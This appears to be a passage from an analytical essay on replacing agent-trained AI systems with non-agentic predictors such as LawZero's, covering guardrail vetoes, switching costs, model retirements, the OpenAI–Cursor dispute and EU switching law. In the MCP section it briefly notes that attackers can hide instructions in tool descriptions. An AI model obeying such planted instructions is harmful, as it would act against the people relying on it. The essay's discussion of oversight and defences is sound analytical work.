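A third harness, PRO-LONG, comes closer to separating the parts. It let Astra write and run programs during play. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. People could therefore read and test the code behind the predictions separately from the model that wrote it. If a predictor could use a program like this to forecast the results of a repair, the maintenance adapter would be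 easier to audit. But an agent-trained model wrote the programs and decided what to put in them, so this too leaves open whether a non-agentic system could do the whole job.

### Whether the sequence would stop at the veto

At the veto stage, the wholesaler gets part of the predictor's benefit while keeping its agent. In this respect, a guardrail resembles a two-way converter, which in Choi's analysis can block a transition.

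A company could have sensible reasons to stop there. Suppose the maintenance agent's accidents cost the wholesaler 100,000 euros a year. Full replacement would prevent 90 per cent of that loss and cost 50,000 a year, while a guardrail would prevent 70 per cent and cost 10,000. If no guardrail were available, the wholesaler would replace the agent and gain 40,000 a year. But once it has the guardrail, replacing the agent would save only another 20,000 and cost another 40,000, so it keeps the agent.

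Now suppose that rare, severe failures also cost outsiders an average of 60,000 a year, and that the guardrail would prevent a third of this loss and full replacement would prevent 90 per cent. Moving from the guardrail to full replacement would then save outsiders another 34,000 a year. The total saving would be 54,000, which is more than the extra cost, but the wholesaler would not receive most of it. The wholesaler would therefore stop at the guardrail, even though full replacement would leave it and the outsiders better off overall.

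Guardrails may also lead companies to buy more agents. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) quotes a researcher at KPMG Canada who thinks a lack of trust is holding companies back from using AI throughout their business, and mentions insurers reluctant to cover losses from it. It also cites a Rand Corporation report which found that spending on trust and security could pay for itself by encouraging adoption. If guardrails reassure companies and their insurers, more companies will buy agents, and the installed base that a predictor eventually has to replace will grow.

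The opposing argument is that a guardrail makes the next step easier. To use the predictor for vetoes, the wholesaler has to connect it to the scaffold, turn proposed repairs into questions and record its errors. Ranking and choice require the same work. If having done this work cut the extra cost of full replacement from 40,000 to 15,000, a saving of 20,000 would be enough for the wholesaler to go ahead. The veto stage also produces data that the old logs lack. Programmers can run blocked repairs on a copy of the system and record what bad repairs do, and a later predictor can train on those records.

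Guardrails could also bring in revenue. Patriquin reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to other companies' models, though its vice-president Catherine Saine said that "maybe at the end" there would be a totally new model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude. He cites a forecast that the market for AI trust, risk and security products will grow to US$21 billion by 2035. But a firm that sells guardrails earns more when its customers run more agents, so success in that market could weaken its interest in replacing those agents.

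LawZero has less reason than most to stop at guardrails. It is a non-profit, and when it announced its Canadian and German funding, it presented guardrails as something to provide on the way to safe advanced AI (LawZero, 2026). Its co-president Sam Ramadori told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. But the wholesaler, its insurer and perhaps a regulator, not LawZero, decide whether the wholesaler goes further, and a guardrail that works well on everyday accidents gives them little reason to do so.

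The move seems likely to stall at the veto wherever the remaining risk falls mostly on outsiders. InfoQ describes a similar delay in companies that let each team choose its own AI models and safeguards. Some put off bringing these under common control until an incident forces them to. Replacing the agent one function at a time would help, because the wholesaler would not have to pay for the whole move at once. It could start with library upgrades and undoing recent changes, where an ordinary program can list the candidates and the predictor needs little help from the old agent. Obscure faults and new features would come last, if at all. *The Strangler Fig Migration Pattern* warns that a company that lacks the will to finish such a migration may end up with "two ways of doing everything", and in this case one of the two would still be the agent.

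## Switching models in deployed agent systems

Companies already replace the decision cores of working agents, usually with newer models. Nearly all of these switches are from one agent-trained model to another, so they mainly provide a lower bound on the cost of switching to a predictor. Moving the wholesaler's returns desk to a predictor would probably cost at least as much as moving it to another agent, and possibly much more.

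### What a company can swap today

The request format is the easiest part to keep when switching models. In OpenAI's Chat Completions format, each request contains the model name, the messages and the list of tools. Many other suppliers accept this format, as do most programs for running open-weight models, so an engineer can often change suppliers by editing a web address, an access key and a model name.

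When suppliers use different request formats, a routing service can translate between them. OpenRouter, for example, takes requests in one format and passes them to models from many suppliers, and it can try a second supplier if the first is down. A company can also run this kind of program, called a proxy, on its own servers. Gartner's *First Take* (2026) recommends using a proxy because a company whose code calls a single supplier directly cannot redirect its work if that supplier goes offline.

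The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, standardises how agents connect to tools. A small server program lists the tools it offers, with a plain-language description of each. The scaffold shows this list to the model and sends the server any call the model makes. A company that connected five agent products to forty tools, with a separate connector for each pair, would need 200 connectors. With MCP it would need at most 45, five for the agents and forty for the tools.

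A scaffold could call an adapter that accepted the shared request format as it would any other model, and a routing service could list the adapter next to the others. As far as format goes, most of the wholesaler's forty tools could work with a predictor on the first day.

MCP also lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive. This would suit Scientist AI, which is meant to call tools only when they improve a prediction. The adapter could let the predictor look up orders freely but route every refund through the guardrail. However, a label is only a claim by whoever wrote the server, and the MCP specification warns against relying on labels from untrusted servers. An attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description, so the adapter should record descriptions as claims too.

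### When the call runs but the work changes

A replacement model may accept an agent system's existing calls (format compatibility) without doing the work those calls were written for (behavioural compatibility). Two suppliers' plans for retiring old models show the difference. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the date when GPT-5 and several related models would stop accepting requests. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), any program that requests them after that date gets an error. Google chose to redirect requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from 1 December. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that code using the old names will keep working but that the answers, speed and cost will change.

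A change in a model's behavior is harder to notice when it doesn't cause an error. If the new model at the wholesaler's returns desk wrote valid refund calls but asked for photographs less often, the wholesaler might find out only months later, from its fraud losses.

A shared format can also hide missing features. In 2025 Anthropic offered a connection that accepted OpenAI's format, but recommended it mainly for testing. The connection ignored some settings, including one that guarantees that tool calls have the required structure.

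Small changes in behaviour take a lot of testing to detect. Suppose a wholesaler's old model settles 95 per cent of returns correctly and its new one 93 per cent. The wholesaler would need about 2,200 returns handled by each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It could replay old cases, but the records would not show how customers would have replied to the new model's letters.

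Silent redirection would be worse with a predictor. If a vendor redirected the name of a predictor trained from scratch to a fine-tuned one, the wholesaler would lose the safety argument without seeing an error. Its contract should therefore specify the exact version and require notice before any substitution.

### How often companies switch, and what it costs

Good data on switching are scarce. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. In the previous year, 11 per cent had changed suppliers, 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 per cent had done neither. The sample is small and the market has changed since then, but the large gap between the first two figures suggests that companies upgrade models much more readily than they change suppliers.

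Suppliers also force companies to switch by retiring models. OpenAI is retiring the August 2025 version of GPT-5 after 16 months, and Anthropic gave its September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tentative retirement date of 30 November 2026, after 14 months. A company that depends on hosted models like these has to change its decision core at least every year or two, even if it is happy with the one it has, but one that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep it as long as it likes.

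TecAdmin says that changing the model's name is enough for most code. Some code needs other changes. GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" setting for reasoning effort, which its smaller successors do not list. One of those successors, GPT-6.1 Terra, can call tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses format. Models fine-tuned from a retired model stop working on the same day as the original, so customers have to repeat the training or do without it.

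Prices also change. Suppliers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The table uses TecAdmin's listed prices and an assumed 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens for the first turn of a return.

| Retired model | Recommended replacement | Old cost of a first turn | New cost of a first turn | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.55 cents | 2.30 cents | 48% |
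| GPT-5 mini | GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.31 cents | 1.15 cents | 271% |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-6 Luna | 0.06 cents | 0.12 cents | 85% |

The table shows that switching between two models from one supplier can nearly quadruple the price of a step, but it doesn't predict the total bill. The replacements are more capable and may need fewer turns. Input that the model has recently processed and stored also costs a little less with Sol than with GPT-5, and this input makes up much of an agent's later turns.

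Companies that built their agents with a supplier's software have more to replace. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, and its Evals dashboard, where customers tested models. A company that relied on both had to rebuild its scaffold and tests by then, less than two weeks before the GPT-5 shutdown.

Agents also leave behind working material that the next model has to understand. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) observes that AI agents in software development keep producing plans, memory records and discarded versions of code, some of it short-lived. Even if a company keeps this material, a predictor might make little use of notes an agent wrote for itself. Schieferdecker also expects control over how software is produced to become more strategic as AI systems do more of the work. The wholesaler might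 see this on a small scale if its old agent wrote most of the forty tools and no clerk or engineer knew them well.

Forced retirements could still make switching to a predictor more attractive. Suppose moving to the supplier's next agent would cost the wholesaler 20,000 euros, mostly for retesting, and moving to a predictor would cost 50,000. In a year when the old model stays available, the predictor's benefits have to justify the full 50,000. When the old model is about to be retired, the wholesaler has to spend 20,000 anyway, so the benefits have to justify only the other 30,000. These numbers are invented, but a vendor of predictors would benefit from tracking when models are due to be retired.

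### A supplier that withdrew, and came back

Cursor is a code editor in which programmers give work to AI models from several companies. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and not provide future ones, including Astra.

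OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI made the decision because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It says that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI also said that it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra.

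OpenAI had commercial reasons too. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says the withdrawal would have strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. It also explains the worry about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Cursor could collect many OpenAI answers to difficult programming tasks, and its new owner also develops the Grok models. Nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing those answers. The risk of copying and the wish to weaken a competitor both favoured withdrawal, so an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

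The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, and neither company disclosed the financial terms.

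Cursor was also in a better position than most customers would be. Anthropic continued to supply Claude, and Cursor's new owner had Grok. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor through their own OpenAI accounts, although IDC notes that they would have lost Cursor's model selection, billing and routing. A company with one supplier and no proxy would have had less than eleven weeks to find another supplier.

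In an earlier case, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf. As in Farrell and Saloner's model, the owner of a component can make a connection expensive or end it when the connection helps a rival.

A predictor that relied on the old agent to propose its actions would face the same danger, because the old agent's vendor could withdraw the agent as soon as the predictor looked like a competitor. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by using a routing service to get proposals from several suppliers. This should be fairly easy, since the guardrail checks every proposal regardless of which supplier it comes from.

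The dispute about outputs matters more for training. The wholesaler's logs could help train a predictor, but they contain thousands of letters and tool calls that the old agent wrote. OpenAI's terms, like those of other suppliers, forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. A predictor that took over the agent's job would very likely count as a competing model, though a guardrail might not. The wholesaler could still supply its own records of what customers claimed and what later turned out to be true, but it should settle the use of the agent's outputs with the vendor before anyone trains on the logs.

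### Open protocols and European switching rules

No supplier can cancel MCP as OpenAI planned to end Cursor's contract. Anthropic transferred the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, after OpenAI, Google and others had adopted it, and anybody may write a server or client without permission. The Chat Completions format is less protected from one supplier's decisions. Other suppliers copy it, but OpenAI decides what its own models accept, and it has already moved tool calling on Terra to the newer format. An adapter that imitated the older format would need updating even though nobody had denied its developers access.

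Open governance also applies only to the connection. If OpenAI had gone through with its decision, Cursor would have lost its supply of OpenAI models, but every MCP server its users had set up would have kept working. This is mostly good for the wholesaler, which wants to keep the tools and replace the model.

The EU's Data Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to support switching. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) summarises its switching rules, which have applied since September 2025. Customers of cloud services can leave on two months' notice and move their assets within 30 days, and from January 2027 their provider may not charge them for switching.

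It is unclear whether this covers AI models, because the Act's recitals are broad and its definitions vague (Latham & Watkins, *EU Data Act*). Gauci's *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* argues that the answer depends on how a company sells its model. A business that pays for a model by the token is in effect renting computing power, so the rules probably apply. A consumer chat service is more like music streaming, which the European Commission's non-binding guidance excludes because the customer pays for music, not computing. The Act also waives some duties for services that are mostly custom-built for one customer. The wholesaler would therefore probably be covered if it bought tokens from a large supplier, but might not be if a consultancy had custom-built its agent.

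Even where the rules apply, they were written to help customers leave a provider. The Next Web points out that they do nothing for customers whose provider cuts them off, as would have happened to Cursor's European users if OpenAI had carried out the cutoff. Article 24, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, limits the technical duties to services that the original provider itself supplies. Gauci adds that the Act gives customers no right to a model's weights or training data.

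Article 23 may also fail to protect a switch from an agent to a predictor. The article, which DATUREX's *Removing obstacles to effective switching* reproduces, covers a move to another service of "the same service type", and the Act defines a type by its main purpose and functions. An agent vendor could argue that a system which only estimates probabilities is of a different type. The wholesaler's best reply would be that the predictor does the agent's job when the adapter is in front of it, but doing that job also weakens the case that the predictor is non-agentic.

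Article 35 of the Act, in the text on EUR-Lex, requires standards for these services to address "behavioural interoperability" as well as the form and meaning of the data. In cloud computing, this means that an exchange produces the expected result. That is reasonable for a database, where the same query should return the same records, but a language model can answer the same request differently on the same day, and nobody has agreed on how close the results should be. The Act is also less demanding for software than for basic computing infrastructure. Providers of rented servers have to help customers reach equivalent functions at the new provider, while software providers mainly have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data.

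These rules may change under amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus. The amendments are not yet law, but the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026.

A US House bill of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the federal government slow down or shut off AI models in an emergency. The bill would give customers no right to switch models, but Gartner cites it as a reason for them to be ready to. A company that followed this advice would already have a proxy where the predictor's adapter has to go. It would probably want another agent as its standby, but the proxy would make it much cheaper to add a predictor later.

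### Who would pay for the adapter

The adapter would cost little compared with the predictor behind it. Ten engineers building it at $250,000 each per year would cost $2.5 million a year, and one adapter for a common format could serve thousands of companies.

LawZero's funding is enough to train small models from scratch and fine-tune larger ones, which is roughly what it plans to do. According to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Bengio, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026. Canada and Germany have since promised 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$214 million at an exchange rate of 1.4), bringing the total to roughly $250 million. Bengio puts the cost of a frontier-scale model in the billions. Even at $2 billion, LawZero would have about an eighth of the money, and it also has salaries to pay. Patriquin reports that it had about 40 staff in July and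 that its co-president, Sam Ramadori, could see it growing to 100 within a year and to well over 300 later.

Bengio told Wiblin that the leading agent vendors have the money to pay for a frontier-scale predictor, but that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might gamble on a different approach, and Bengio called this plausible, though neither named a company. LawZero's vice-president, Catherine Saine, has mentioned working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer valued at 6.8 billion US dollars, to build LawZero's method into their products. Such a company could earn money from either system, like the electrical manufacturers that sold equipment for both alternating and direct current.

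Customers would pay the running costs, which depend heavily on whether the supplier stores context and charges less for reusing it. Not every supplier does. In the earlier example, the agent's first turn costs 2.3 cents. For the same turn, an adapter with twenty candidate actions has to send 41 questions. If the predictor is priced the same as GPT-6.2 Sol, each question adds 100 tokens to the 10,000 of context, and each answer takes ten, the turn costs 83 cents, or 36 times as much as the agent's. If the supplier stores the context after the first question and charges its lower rate for reusing it, the cost falls to about 7 cents, or three times as much as the agent's. A returns desk could accept 7 cents a step, but 83 cents would be hard to justify for small refunds.

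Insurers benefit from fewer accidents, so they could offer lower premiums to companies that install a predictor. Patriquin reports that major insurers have so far been reluctant to cover AI losses at all. To set a discount, they would need claims data comparing companies that use predictors with companies that don't, and those data can't exist until some companies install predictors without a discount. Insurers would also count only the losses they cover, which leaves out much of the harm to strangers.

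Governments have the best reason to pay for that part, because their citizens bear it. The Canadian government has already started, but its stated purpose is to add a guardrail to agents, which is narrower than replacing them. When Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, presented the national strategy in June, he described LawZero's system as "intended to provide oversight for the agentic systems" of the leading developers. A government that wanted companies to go beyond the veto stage would probably have to pay for the later stages separately, for example by buying predictors for its own offices or subsidising the first firms to retire an agent.
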